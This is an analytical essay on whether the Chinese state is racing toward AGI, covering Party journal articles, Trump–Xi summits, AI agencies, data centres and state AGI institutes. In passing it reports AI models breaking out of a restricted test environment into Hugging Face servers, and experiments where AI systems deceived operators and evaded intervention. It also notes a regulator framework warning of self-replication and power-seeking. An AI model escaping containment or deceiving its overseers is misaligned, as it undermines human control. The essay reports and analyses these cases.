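That fits Chen's article, as you would expect from a minister of state security, but it is too sweeping as an account of the whole government. The Straits Times describes an AI safety framework that experts produced in 2024 under the guidance of China's cyberspace regulator. The experts wrote that nobody could rule out future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, developing self-awareness and seeking power. The 2025 version added a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before these steps. In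 May 2026 the regulator and other agencies told developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and named "operational loss of control" as a risk.

Chinese officials therefore worry about at least two things: foreigners using AI against the Party, and AI that nobody controls. Chen wrote about the first. He didn't call for a Chinese superintelligence to match the American one, although alarm about a rival's technology can lead a government to seek its own. American scientists first urged work on an atomic bomb partly because they feared Germany would build one.

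### *Qiushi* in 2026

Writers in *Qiushi* and its sister publications often returned to AI during 2026. In April, Guo and colleagues, from the journal's economics desk and a government-linked research institute, placed China in the first tier of AI powers and said it had an opportunity to move from keeping pace with its rivals to leading them. They described a "global intelligence competition", but they thought the initiative would go to whoever had the richest uses for AI, the closest integration with industry and the most feedback from factories. They cited a heavy-equipment maker in Shandong that used an AI system to cut the time needed to design a production process from several weeks to less than 72 hours.

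Yu Xiaohui focuses more on the frontier in his May article. Yu heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute that advises on technology policy. He writes that AI has reached "human-level" or even "superhuman" performance in some fields and is moving from "passive training" to "self-evolution". His evidence is that leading models now follow one another within weeks instead of months and have grown from millions of parameters to trillions. He doesn't give evidence of AI improving itself, which "self-evolution" seems to imply. He concludes that Chinese companies can often catch up on key technologies within one or two model release cycles.

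Yu talks of winning the "strategic initiative" and believes that larger inputs still produce better models, but he also sees diminishing returns, so he stresses efficiency. Like the Five-Year Plan, he places the commanding heights in AI's industrial applications. His article shows that an institute close to the government follows the frontier carefully and wants China near it, but not that the government has a plan to reach AGI first.

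*人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("What we need more as AI grows stronger"), a June 2026 essay by Yang Jianlei in *Red Flag Manuscript* (红旗文稿), deals more directly with the purpose of AI. Yang argues that people really want AI to extend human abilities, not to be a separate "mind". He warns that panic about machines replacing people and the belief that algorithms can solve everything could both lead to strategic misjudgement. He also complains that China has followed Western breakthroughs too often, and he thinks the new-style whole-nation system could support slow and risky basic research. But he wants a cheaper path than the Western habit of piling up computing power and electricity.

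"Wen Ping", a pen name, discussed the idea of AI as a tool in *Qiushi* in July, quoting Marx and the ancient philosopher Zhuangzi. The essay is mostly about human dignity. Wen Ping worries that people will accept an algorithm's judgement in place of their own and that society will become a testing ground for optimisation, and proposes laws, ethics reviews, corporate responsibility and public education as remedies. Wen Ping uses "human control" to mean that citizens and officials should not defer to software. Such deference is already a problem and has little to do with AGI.

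Zhong Yan's article, which appeared on *Qiushi*'s website nine days later, is about AI systems escaping human control. During a cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model broke out of their restricted environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Zhong Yan compares them to an exam candidate who leaves the room and searches the teacher's desk for the answers. The article then gives the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that people lose control of AI completely, and a rebuttal from Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist.

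*Tongyong rengong zhineng* appears in this article too, and this time its meaning is clear. Zhong Yan uses it to report Elon Musk's view that once AGI exists, AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's survival. Translating the term as "general-purpose AI", the kind companies already sell, would make no sense there. Party writers can therefore use the term in the American sense, but here it describes an American entrepreneur's warning, not a Chinese goal. Zhong Yan concludes that loss of control is a growing concern and that China should certainly not stop developing AI.

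The sentence that drew most attention abroad appeared in *Qiushi* on 16 November, in an essay signed with another pen name, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (*zhineng baofa*, 智能爆发) AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even create major risks that "threaten human survival".

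In English, "intelligence explosion" usually means that AI improves itself faster and faster until it far surpasses people. In the LessWrong essay *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. Qing Yuan's wording favours the stronger meaning. The paragraph before the phrase describes advanced agents that show signs of continuing "self-evolution" and whose limits are hard to predict, and in the sentence containing the phrase, the agents' goals diverge from human ones.

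According to a post by jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called Qing Yuan's article in the Party's leading theoretical journal the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post also gives the reply that the article may reflect only the journal's own view and not a change of policy, which is compatible with Sheehan's point. The same fear had already appeared in technical safety documents, and The Straits Times mentions an earlier expert commentary on the cyberspace regulator's website about AI risks to human survival.

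The rest of the essay favours the more cautious reading. The sentence comes near the end of a long paragraph on cross-border risks, after deepfakes of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan ends the paragraph by concluding that no country can manage such risks alone, then discusses the concentration of AI in rich countries, the slowness of international negotiations and the harm done by unilateral export controls. Qing Yuan proposes gradual international cooperation but doesn't ask Chinese laboratories to slow down. One would expect such a request if the leadership had just concluded that those laboratories might cause human extinction.

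Other official media were much less alarmed. In a September commentary in the *Beijing Youth Daily*, *最该被恐惧的，是手握“致命武器”的人* ("The people to fear most are those holding the 'deadly weapon'"), Yu Yongjie (于永杰, 2026) described fear of an AI apocalypse as largely Western. He argued that people in the West distrust the companies that control AI, whereas the Chinese trust a strong state to correct them. Still, he did not call the fear groundless. The Party allowed both views in print within two months, so it probably has no settled line on whether AI threatens humanity.

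### Trump and Xi on "super intelligence"

Qing Yuan's essay came out three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, at their third summit of the year. They had already discussed AI at the White House in September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported a White House statement that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's summary of the September talks, described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), says Xi proposed continuing a dialogue on AI and working together to prevent its misuse and abuse, so he may not have adopted the idea behind the new term. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs.

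The accounts of the November meeting differ in a similar way:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | "Superintelligence" or "SI" | AI |
| General message | Some "joint guardrails", but regulation could hamper innovation | AI should remain under human control |
| Military use | Humans must take part in decisions | No written commitment |

Trump said that he and Xi shared a strong interest in superintelligence but didn't go into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that the two leaders' general messages differed, with Trump opposing global regulation and Xi calling for cooperation on safety. The most concrete claim came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said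 after returning to Washington that the leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Faisal (2026) explains in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* that "SI" is just the Trump administration's preferred name for advanced AI, so American officials may use it for systems that armies could deploy today. Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", so by his account it wouldn't limit a race.

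China's record of the November meeting is short and adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs. Voice of America reported that the agreement on military AI appeared in no written statement after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that a week later neither side had explained how it would work. Xi may well have agreed to it in conversation, but China could accept such a rule without expecting superintelligence, because commanders have good reasons to keep a fallible program away from major decisions. The American accounts are therefore poor evidence that Xi has AGI in mind. The Chinese summaries repeat what he said in Shanghai in July.

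### Does fear of AGI show belief in it?

The cyberspace regulator's experts described self-replication and power-seeking in some detail, so parts of the Chinese state regard very advanced AI as possible. Readers who think China is racing sometimes take warnings like Qing Yuan's as an admission, reasoning that nobody plans for a machine that escapes human control without expecting one. The experts' descriptions give that reasoning some support.

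But governments prepare for many events they consider unlikely and don't want, such as reactor meltdowns and new pandemics. The wording of the 2024 framework, that the scenario could not be ruled out, fits this kind of planning. Much of the recent worry also concerns models that already exist. Xue and Chen mention experiments in which AI systems deceived their operators and evaded intervention, and Zhong Yan was reacting to a real break-in. A government can want stronger controls on such systems without any view on when AGI will arrive.

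Fear can also make a government less willing to build something. Out of fear, Zeng Yi recommended slowing down, and Zhong Yan called for faster governance while development continued. Outsiders cannot tell from either man's concern whether the state is funding a crash programme.

Warnings about AI are also diplomatically useful to China. Xi called for human control while offering Chinese leadership in global governance, and Qing Yuan used the danger to argue against American export controls. But when Anthropic called for AI development to slow down, China's *Global Times* attacked the proposal as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. Chinese officials may be sincere about the danger, but a state newspaper's hostility to one American proposal suggests they wouldn't accept restraint on just any terms.

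### Could modest words hide a race?

Chinese leaders' relative silence about AGI could also be read as concealment. On this view, they have reason to keep quiet because open talk of beating the United States to superintelligence would invite tighter export controls. BigGo Finance reported that the United States restricted chip sales again just before the November summit. China's secret lithography project is a precedent for such silence.

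Chinese leaders talk openly about technological rivalry, which they would probably hide if they were hiding a race to AGI. Xi talked about global competition in 2018 and about whole-nation methods in 2025. Guo and colleagues described a contest that China could lead, in a journal that foreign governments read closely. The Five-Year Plan calls for decisive breakthroughs in chips, which Washington is trying to deny China. Beijing seems comfortable admitting that it wants to win at technology, but its officials usually describe winning in terms of factories, applications, domestic supply chains and influence over global rules.

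A mass campaign would also be hard to run through coded language. Provinces and companies take their cues from leaders' speeches and Party journals, and in 2026 the message in both was to put AI to use. If Xi wanted the whole system to pursue AGI, he would eventually have to say so. That argument doesn't apply to a small project with a few laboratories and a secret budget, because its leaders could give orders privately without changing the public line on AI Plus.

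Speeches alone can neither rule out a centrally directed AGI project nor support a belief in one. The claim that China is racing to build AGI, openly or secretly, becomes impossible to test if both talk of AGI and silence about it count as proof. Money, chips and research assignments are better evidence than what officials say or leave unsaid.

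## Who runs AI policy in China, and do they want the same things?

Even a secret order to build AGI would need someone to carry it out. For the atomic bomb, that was Zhou Enlai's commission, which could overrule the ministries. Several powerful bodies share responsibility for AI, but they have different jobs and answer to different members of the leadership.

### The commission, the ministries and the regulator

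The Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party added in 2023, looks most like Zhou's. It oversees the drive for technological self-reliance. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang heads it, but the public did not learn this until 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*. IGCC (2025), a University of California research institute, describes the commission as part of Xi's growing command over science.

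If China had an AGI project, Ding's commission would be the obvious body to run it, but its known work is much broader. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes it as a body that coordinates state programmes in AI, chips and data infrastructure and spreads successful local experiments. Ding is responsible for all of science and technology, unlike Zhou, who had a bomb to deliver. Ding himself talks mostly about self-reliance, which was his theme at a national science conference in January 2026 (China Daily, 2026). In April he called for AI that could withstand outside pressure and for its faster use in the real economy, according to Digital Watch's *China pushes AI self-reliance while expanding global cooperation*.

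The Ministry of Science and Technology serves as the commission's office and led the work on the 2017 AI plan. Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that it still advises top leaders on where AI is heading and funds major national projects. An AGI programme could also fit within the ministry, though its role in AI regulation has shrunk since 2023.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, now has more influence over AI policy as a whole. Before 2023, its AI work mainly concerned computing facilities. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently asked it to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, though nobody announced this and Sheehan can't tell how well it works. The NDRC also leads the implementation of AI Plus. The Wire China reported that in March 2025 the NDRC announced a 1 trillion yuan guidance fund,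 which uses state money to attract other investors. NDRC officials want growth and dislike duplicate spending.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wants AI in factories. It is listed first among the many agencies that issued the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, and it writes many of the technical standards that companies follow. By August 2026, China had nearly 200 key standards for AI, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

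The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, writes and enforces most of the binding rules on AI. Its first concern has been what the public sees and reads. The Asia Society notes that its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, ranks above him, so there are few layers between the regulator and Xi.

None of these bodies has any publicly known authority over an AGI effort. The Asia Society calls the system "fragmented by design" because Xi has divided responsibility for AI among several senior leaders instead of giving it to one. The military has a separate channel for following AI research. The Asia Society is mainly concerned with who could judge the dangers of frontier models, but the same division of power would also get in the way of building them.

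Johnson, by contrast, calls AGI a top-priority project within an "increasingly centralized" planning apparatus. He is right about the centralisation, as Ding's commission shows. But leaders can also centralise power over technology to get domestic chips, which is closer to what Ding asks for.

Rivalry between ministries does not rule out a national project either. The Party created Zhou's commission because the ministries were divided. The NDRC's unannounced role also shows that leaders can give an agency an important job without telling the public. Outsiders still found out, partly because the NDRC began to appear second among the signatories of major AI rules. An AGI office with power over several ministries would probably leave similar traces.

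### Four periods since 2017

Different agencies have had the most influence over AI policy as leaders' priorities have changed. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a history for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, divides AI policy since 2017 into four periods. Singer and Sheehan argue that leaders loosen control when they think China is behind and the economy needs help, and tighten it when they feel strong.

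| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Investment and few rules, with the science ministry in the lead |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States, or ahead in some fields | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | A crackdown on technology companies, with the internet regulator in the lead |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules and more influence for the NDRC |
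| Since early 2025 | Near the frontier, after DeepSeek | Still weak | Unsettled |

By 2020 Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition, and China's leaders seem to have concluded that the industry could withstand a crackdown. They stopped the payments company Ant Group from listing on the stock market, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 weakened that confidence, a month after the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips. China was also dealing with a property crisis and protests against its Covid lockdowns, and the leadership could no longer risk frightening its technology companies.

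Four periods are a small sample, and the first fits the theory poorly. China's economy was growing well in 2017, yet the government left AI companies mostly alone. Leaders' assessment of Chinese AI seems to have mattered more than the growth rate.

This history is also evidence against Johnson's claim that AGI has been a fixed national goal since 2017, because leaders with that goal would hardly have spent two years punishing some of the companies best placed to reach it. However, few people in 2020 expected language models to improve so fast, so the crackdown is weak evidence about what leaders want now. Their reaction to ChatGPT is more relevant. They gave up some control to help companies catch up, which goes a small way towards meeting the sixth test, that other aims give way to AGI. But they were catching up with a product that Americans already had, and they badly needed new sources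 of growth.

### Ernie Bot waits for permission

Baidu, China's main search company, released its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users only in March 2023. In April the internet regulator published draft rules for such services that would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and their models' answers. No developer could do that with a program that had learned from a large part of the internet and sometimes made things up.

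Chinese scholars held round tables and published suggestions for softer wording, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. Singer and Sheehan found many of the scholars' suggestions in the final rules of July 2023. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the general public at the end of August, more than five months after its first release.

A government that believed it was in a close race would have had good reason to let the country's best-known chatbot launch sooner. The delay affected Baidu's research less, because the rules govern services offered to the public and a company can train a model without releasing it. But Baidu lost months of public use that would have helped it find where its model fails.

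Today a company must test and register a chatbot before offering it to the Chinese public. Standards bodies under the regulator explain what to test, and the regulator's own teams check how models respond to politically sensitive questions. Officials have become much quicker at this. Companies filed 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Singer and Sheehan suggest that the regulator may also have become less afraid of chatbots, because a bad answer about Tiananmen reaches only one person while a social media post can reach millions.

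Companies won a faster and clearer procedure, but the Party kept its say over their models' output. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, finds that the Party's information control is embedded in Chinese models and now spreads abroad through them. According to Sheehan, the regulator has also turned to psychological harm, cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents over the past two years. Testing for these could slow releases again.

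### "Should every province…?"

Local officials want investment, tax revenue and a good record to show their superiors, so they hurry to join any industry Beijing names as a favourite. Liaoning, a province known for heavy industry, set out to build an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) reports that the Party secretary of Guangxi, a southern region with little AI industry, said the region "cannot be absent" from AI.

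Data centres were an easy way to take part. In 2022 Beijing began a programme to put more of them in the west, where electricity is cheap, and local governments across the country joined in. A Reuters investigation in the Malay Mail (2025) used procurement documents to identify 24.7 billion yuan of state investment in computing centres in 2024, about ten times the figure for 2023. Investors and local governments often built before they had customers, because they expected government offices and state companies to buy the computing power. Four people in the industry estimated that only about 20% to 30% of capacity was in use. Local governments and companies cancelled more than 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

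In July 2025 Xi complained to a conference on cities that officials everywhere kept proposing the same kinds of project, such as new-energy vehicles, AI and computing power. He asked whether every province should really "be developing in these directions", in Fu's translation. The next month an NDRC official promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition", according to Fortune (2025). By then the NDRC had begun a national review of data centres and banned local governments from taking part in small ones.

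The Five-Year Plan continued this effort by calling for the "orderly construction" of computing facilities. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China interpreted the phrase as a claim to decide where the facilities go. DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the NDRC and the energy regulator required planners to pair new data centres with renewable power. The same month, Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026) reported rumours of new limits on what local governments could build.

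Local officials kept building anyway. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a small coastal town in Guangdong where officials announced a 100 billion yuan computing park on a barren island, a year after Xi's question. Jiashan, a county near Shanghai, had just opened the first part of a 5 billion yuan centre. These projects show how slowly even a public complaint from Xi changes what local officials do, though they may be sensible investments, since both places are close to rich cities with many customers.

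Beijing has had more success influencing where computing capacity is located. By March 2026, more than 80% of China's AI computing capacity was in eight national hubs, according to CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster. Officials had also connected about 72% of it to a national platform that can monitor and redirect its use. Such a platform might one day help an AGI project, but its stated purpose is to find customers for spare capacity.

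Senior officials don't fully agree on how much the state should direct AI development. In May, Ding wanted stronger central planning of the computing network, according to Caixin Global (2026). A month later, the NDRC's spokesperson said market forces would play the decisive role in the network, Zhang (2026) reported.

Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, tracked more than 1,000 sites and found high vacancy alongside a shortage of capacity for AI, so the picture of empty data centres is also out of date. A computing executive quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* said much the same at a Shanghai conference in November. Much of the capacity local governments built was evidently the wrong kind or in the wrong place. A state gathering compute for AGI would have tried to prevent this from the start.

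### Taxi drivers and robotaxis

AI Plus is meant to raise productivity, which often means fewer workers for the same output. In Wuhan, taxi and ride-hailing drivers protested against Baidu's driverless taxis, drawing national attention. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, thinks such worries explain a sentence about employment in the AI Plus document. He has also heard rumours that the NDRC commissioned a large study of AI and unemployment. If so, the ministry responsible for spreading AI is also worried that AI will put people out of work.

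Fu collected many similar doubts from Chinese economists. Cai Fang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, points to industrial robots that have already replaced workers and argues that technical progress doesn't trickle down to employment. Huang Yiping, of Peking University, fears that workers may lose a stable income as factories begin to run with hardly any people. Li Tao, of Beijing Normal University, wrote in *Qiushi* that the state should put employment first, which could include better unemployment insurance and pensions. Fu doubts that Xi will go far in that direction, because Xi has criticised Western-style welfare for making people lazy.

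Other critics think AI will do too little. The economist Wu Xiaoying notes that heavy investment in AI has not yet shown up in national productivity. The internet regulator's chief engineer, Sun Weimin, has called large models overhyped and said they are still some way from real production tools. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, called the repeated development of basic models a huge waste of resources, though his company already had one and would gain if others stopped. Even Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, described the field as "exciting on the surface, but chaotic" underneath. He wants more basic research and less attention to large models.

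Fu goes too far in calling scepticism about language models the prevailing consensus. His survey evidence dates from March 2023, before the public had used a Chinese chatbot, and because his article is about sceptics, its quotes can't show how common their view is. But his examples show that respected people can question the value of large models in public. Mao's bomb programme allowed no such debate, although it was secret and AI policy mostly is not.

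The worries about jobs mostly concern drivers, factory hands and migrant workers, not the office staff AGI would also threaten. Arcesati wrote in early 2026 that the risk of unemployment from AI had only slowly entered official debate (*China's next five-year bet on AI*).

### Solar panels and electric cars

Local governments also copied each other in solar panels and electric vehicles and built far too many factories, yet China came to lead the world in both. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University, writing in the DigiChina forum, calls the green technology revolution "a huge mess that just might save the world". He reports that China added 55 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2021 and 315 gigawatts in 2025, and that its manufacturers can now make 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year.

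So waste and rivalry are no reason to expect China to fail at AI. They can even help, because dozens of competing companies drive prices down and the best survive. But competition helps some parts of AI more than others. A badly planned solar factory still makes panels that people can use anywhere, whereas chips spread across a hundred half-empty data centres are much harder to combine for training one large model, because training needs very fast connections between chips. Many centres also mix chips from different makers, which makes them even harder to combine.

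Local competition suits spreading the use of AI better than it suits developing AGI. Running finished models for hospitals and factories is more like selling solar panels, because many sites can share the work and a province can adapt an open-weight model instead of training its own.

The comparison with solar power and electric cars doesn't support the argument for central direction. Beijing chose to favour those industries, but provinces and companies fought over how to build them, and no one in Beijing designed the electric cars that succeeded. In the DigiChina forum, Charles Sun of Yale writes that in AI, too, the state is "not directing firms to build specific models", but makes some choices cheaper than others and lets companies respond. Yu calls this "managed pluralism", which seems a better description than a single plan or a free-for-all.

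If Reuters is right about the secret lithography project, the government can direct a project centrally when it wants to. The division in AI policy therefore looks more like a choice than a weakness. Under this arrangement, a Chinese company might well reach AGI with the help of cheap electricity and public investment, even if no official told it to try.

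## Does the state fund its own research towards AGI?

Several state-backed Chinese institutes, as well as companies, are trying to build AGI, and one of the institutes has no other purpose. William Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on Chinese open sources, and his colleagues at CSET argue in a series of reports that these institutes are part of a state effort to reach AGI by several routes at once. They make the strongest case for a state AGI project, because they point to laboratories, staff and machines as well as official wording. Anyone who follows only the chatbot companies could miss this evidence.

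### Climbing Everest to reach the Moon

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Chinese state funds other routes to AGI as well as language models, because leading Chinese scientists share its doubt that more data and chips can fix the models' faults. Language models learn from text, with no experience of what the words refer to, and the paper attributes their invented facts and poor reasoning to this. If the doubt is right, American companies have bet on the wrong method. The other routes include brain-inspired AI, which imitates the structure or learning rules of biological brains, and embodied AI, in which a system learns by acting in physical or simulated surroundings.

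Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), is the bluntest of these scientists. He says China's progress with large models is like climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the Moon. Zeng Yi, who wanted to slow down for safety, builds networks whose artificial neurons send timed pulses, as brain cells do. But others want to add to language models rather than replace them. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, expects models to keep improving as they get larger and would combine them with robots and brain simulation.

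To see whether the scientists' research matched their statements, Hannas and colleagues searched for papers since 2021, mainly by Chinese authors, that dealt with both general AI and language models. They found 35 in a database and another 43 through a web search. They dropped 15 as off topic, and a specialist read the other 63 and picked out 24 as examples of work on the models' weaknesses. Five of the scientists they had quoted were among the authors, so those five do research what they talk about.

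The search covered only papers on this subject, so it can't show how common such doubts are in China or how much the state spends on research into them. Several of the 24 papers are also about improving or better understanding language models. One is about adapting them efficiently to new tasks, and another surveys their tendency to generate false information. American laboratories do the same kind of work without giving up on language models.

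The technical doubt has become less convincing. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test in which a program must work out the aims and rules of unfamiliar environments. The model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between steps. Tang Jie, one of the quoted scientists, is a Tsinghua University professor and co-founder of the AI company Z.ai. He had argued that human-level AI must be "embodied in the world", but *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that he now calls AI that improves its own development a critical path to AGI. None of this shows that the state has stopped funding the other routes, and Zhu has not changed his mind.

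### Tong Tong

Peking University's *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes Zhu's institute as a non-profit supported by the Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology. It was founded in 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release. According to CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, no other Chinese laboratory so openly makes AGI its sole mission. The institute has recruited about 30 leading scientists who trained at American and British universities, and its premises have room for 1,000 staff. CSET's summary doesn't give the institute's actual staff numbers or budget.

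Its method is "small data, big tasks", the opposite of language models, which learn one simple task from a huge amount of text. Zhu wants a program that learns many tasks from little data, as a child does, and that has goals of its own. His main example is Tong Tong, a simulated girl. In an interview with the state broadcaster CGTN, transcribed in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he says his team started the program in a small room with toys, then gave it a flat and a family, and later a kindergarten and a town.

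The institute presented Tong Tong 3.0 in March 2026. Xiao Jing, a Tencent journalist, reports that by the team's own measure, some of the program's abilities match those of a five- or six-year-old (晓静 (2026), in *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏*, "Zhu Songchun: don't let 'Musk worship' lead China's AI industry astray"). Xiao adds that its commercial viability is still unproven.

Zhu has told high-level state bodies that his project is as important as "Two Bombs, One Satellite". But he had a project to promote, and the comparison doesn't show that the leadership agreed. In July 2026 he complained to Xiao that investors want projects they can package and sell quickly, and that it is hard to get support for original research that needs five or ten years. He was talking mostly about private money, but the head of a crash programme would have less reason to worry about investors.

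Zhu also rejects the idea that China should join an American race. In a speech to the Shanghai AI conference that month, he called the "AGI race" a story that Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington use to draw the world's capital to the United States. He wanted China to take the "strategic initiative" in AGI by its own route.

Other state-backed institutes are taking different approaches. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation hosts Zeng's brain-inspired laboratory but also developed a large model, Zidong Taichu, with Huawei. Qian reports that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence expected the main path to AGI in 2026 to become "world models", which predict how surroundings will respond to an action. According to the technology outlet Jiqizhixin (机器之心's *社会智能补上AGI第三极 理解人心的新路径* (2026), "Social intelligence adds a third pole to AGI"), a team at another of the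 Chinese Academy of Sciences' institutes is teaching existing large models to understand people's beliefs and intentions, which it considers a missing part of AGI. Zhu calls this kind of model a dead end.

Some of these scientists have access to the top leadership. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, understands AGI as machines that perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world, as Qian notes. But Xi's published remarks at that session were about chips, software and applications.

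### A social simulator in Wuhan

Hannas, Chang and Chou's most detailed example of state research comes from *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025). Two projects share a high-tech zone in Wuhan, a large industrial and university city in central China.

The first began in May 2021, when the Institute of Automation, Huawei and the zone announced a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform". Its immediate aim was to bring AI into local industry, science and commerce. A new institute, Wuhan AI Research, followed that December with a planned team of 200. The Zidong Taichu model, with a claimed 100 billion parameters, runs at the city's AI computing centre. By September 2024 the centre reportedly served 300 companies.

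Peking University leads the second project through an institute set up in November 2022 with Zhu as chief scientist. Its researchers are building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society that they say contains millions of people. They feed it data on individuals, groups and public services. Officials could use it to test policies, watch population flows and get early warning of trouble. The researchers also expect it to help produce AGI, because AI agents inside it would learn from something closer to human life than a collection of web pages. Zhu presented version 1.0 in October 2024.

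Hannas and colleagues think Wuhan is a test bed for a "nationwide rollout". They cite Wuhan AI Research's slogan, "based in Wuhan, radiating to Hubei, and serving the whole country", but a local institute that wanted national customers would choose a similar one. They also cite similar simulation work at Tsinghua and the fact that Chinese programmes often start with a local demonstration. This evidence is compatible with a national plan, but they identify no central order, budget or schedule for one.

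They also say that a January 2025 guide from the National Natural Science Foundation, a major state funder of research, confirmed state backing for the simulator. The passage they quote invites research on realistic simulated environments for AI agents but doesn't mention Wuhan or a simulated society. The simulator has public support, since a state university leads the work in a government development zone, but that does not show that Beijing has adopted it.

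The paper gives no total cost, but the computing centre's capacity, 400 petaflops in September 2024, gives some idea of scale. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* equates roughly four petaflops with one Nvidia H100, a powerful American AI chip, when comparing Chinese and American data centres. At that rate the centre equals about 100 H100s, or perhaps 400 if it uses a stricter measure of capacity. Wuhan as a whole expected to have 75 times as much capacity in 2025, but that total includes supercomputers and telecom companies' data centres that serve many other users.

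Political control is a more convincing reason for the state to like this research. Censors struggle with language models because nobody can fully predict their answers. Zhu proposes building values into an AI from the start to guide what it explores and learns. Hannas and colleagues conclude that Party values would drive such a system. That is plausible in China, although the values in Zhu's own test have general names such as "self-value" and "group value". If the method worked, the Party could have a more capable AI that was also obedient.

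### Robots that might become something more

Embodied AI has attracted much more official support than Tong Tong. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) lists more than a dozen policies and events between May 2023 and October 2025. Some mention AGI directly. A grading guide from China's National Library of Standards ranks embodied systems by intelligence, with AGI as the top grade. In April 2025, Shanghai's economic commission issued "AGI innovation tasks", the first of which was to build computing facilities, data and models for training robots.

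One view is that China can pursue two goals with the same robots. A robot in a factory earns money and relieves a shortage of workers, while the data from its mistakes may help researchers build a more general intelligence. CSET made the same point in reply to American commentators who had praised China for preferring practical AI to AGI. Many Chinese scientists agree. Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua professor who helped start AI research in China, has written that embodied intelligence will raise AI to the level of AGI.

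However, officials mostly measure success in robots. Beijing's plan for 2025 to 2027 aims for more than 100 key technologies, some 10,000 robots in use and an industry worth 100 billion yuan. The city could meet all these targets without generally intelligent robots. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) emphasises that embodied AI could help with China's slow economy and ageing population, and mentions that it might "in theory" also bring a lead in the race to AGI. *Embodied AI*, a study for the German institute MERICS (Chang, Arcesati and Junusova, 2026), attributes the many robotics policies and funds to Xi's faith that technology can solve economic, social and governance problems.

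Hannas and colleagues concede that the research may lead only to better robots, since embodiment doesn't automatically produce AGI. They counted 199 academic papers from the twelve most productive institutions between January 2022 and September 2025, and may have included some joint papers more than once. Their search probably missed some work, but this is a small output for what they call a "sustained national effort".

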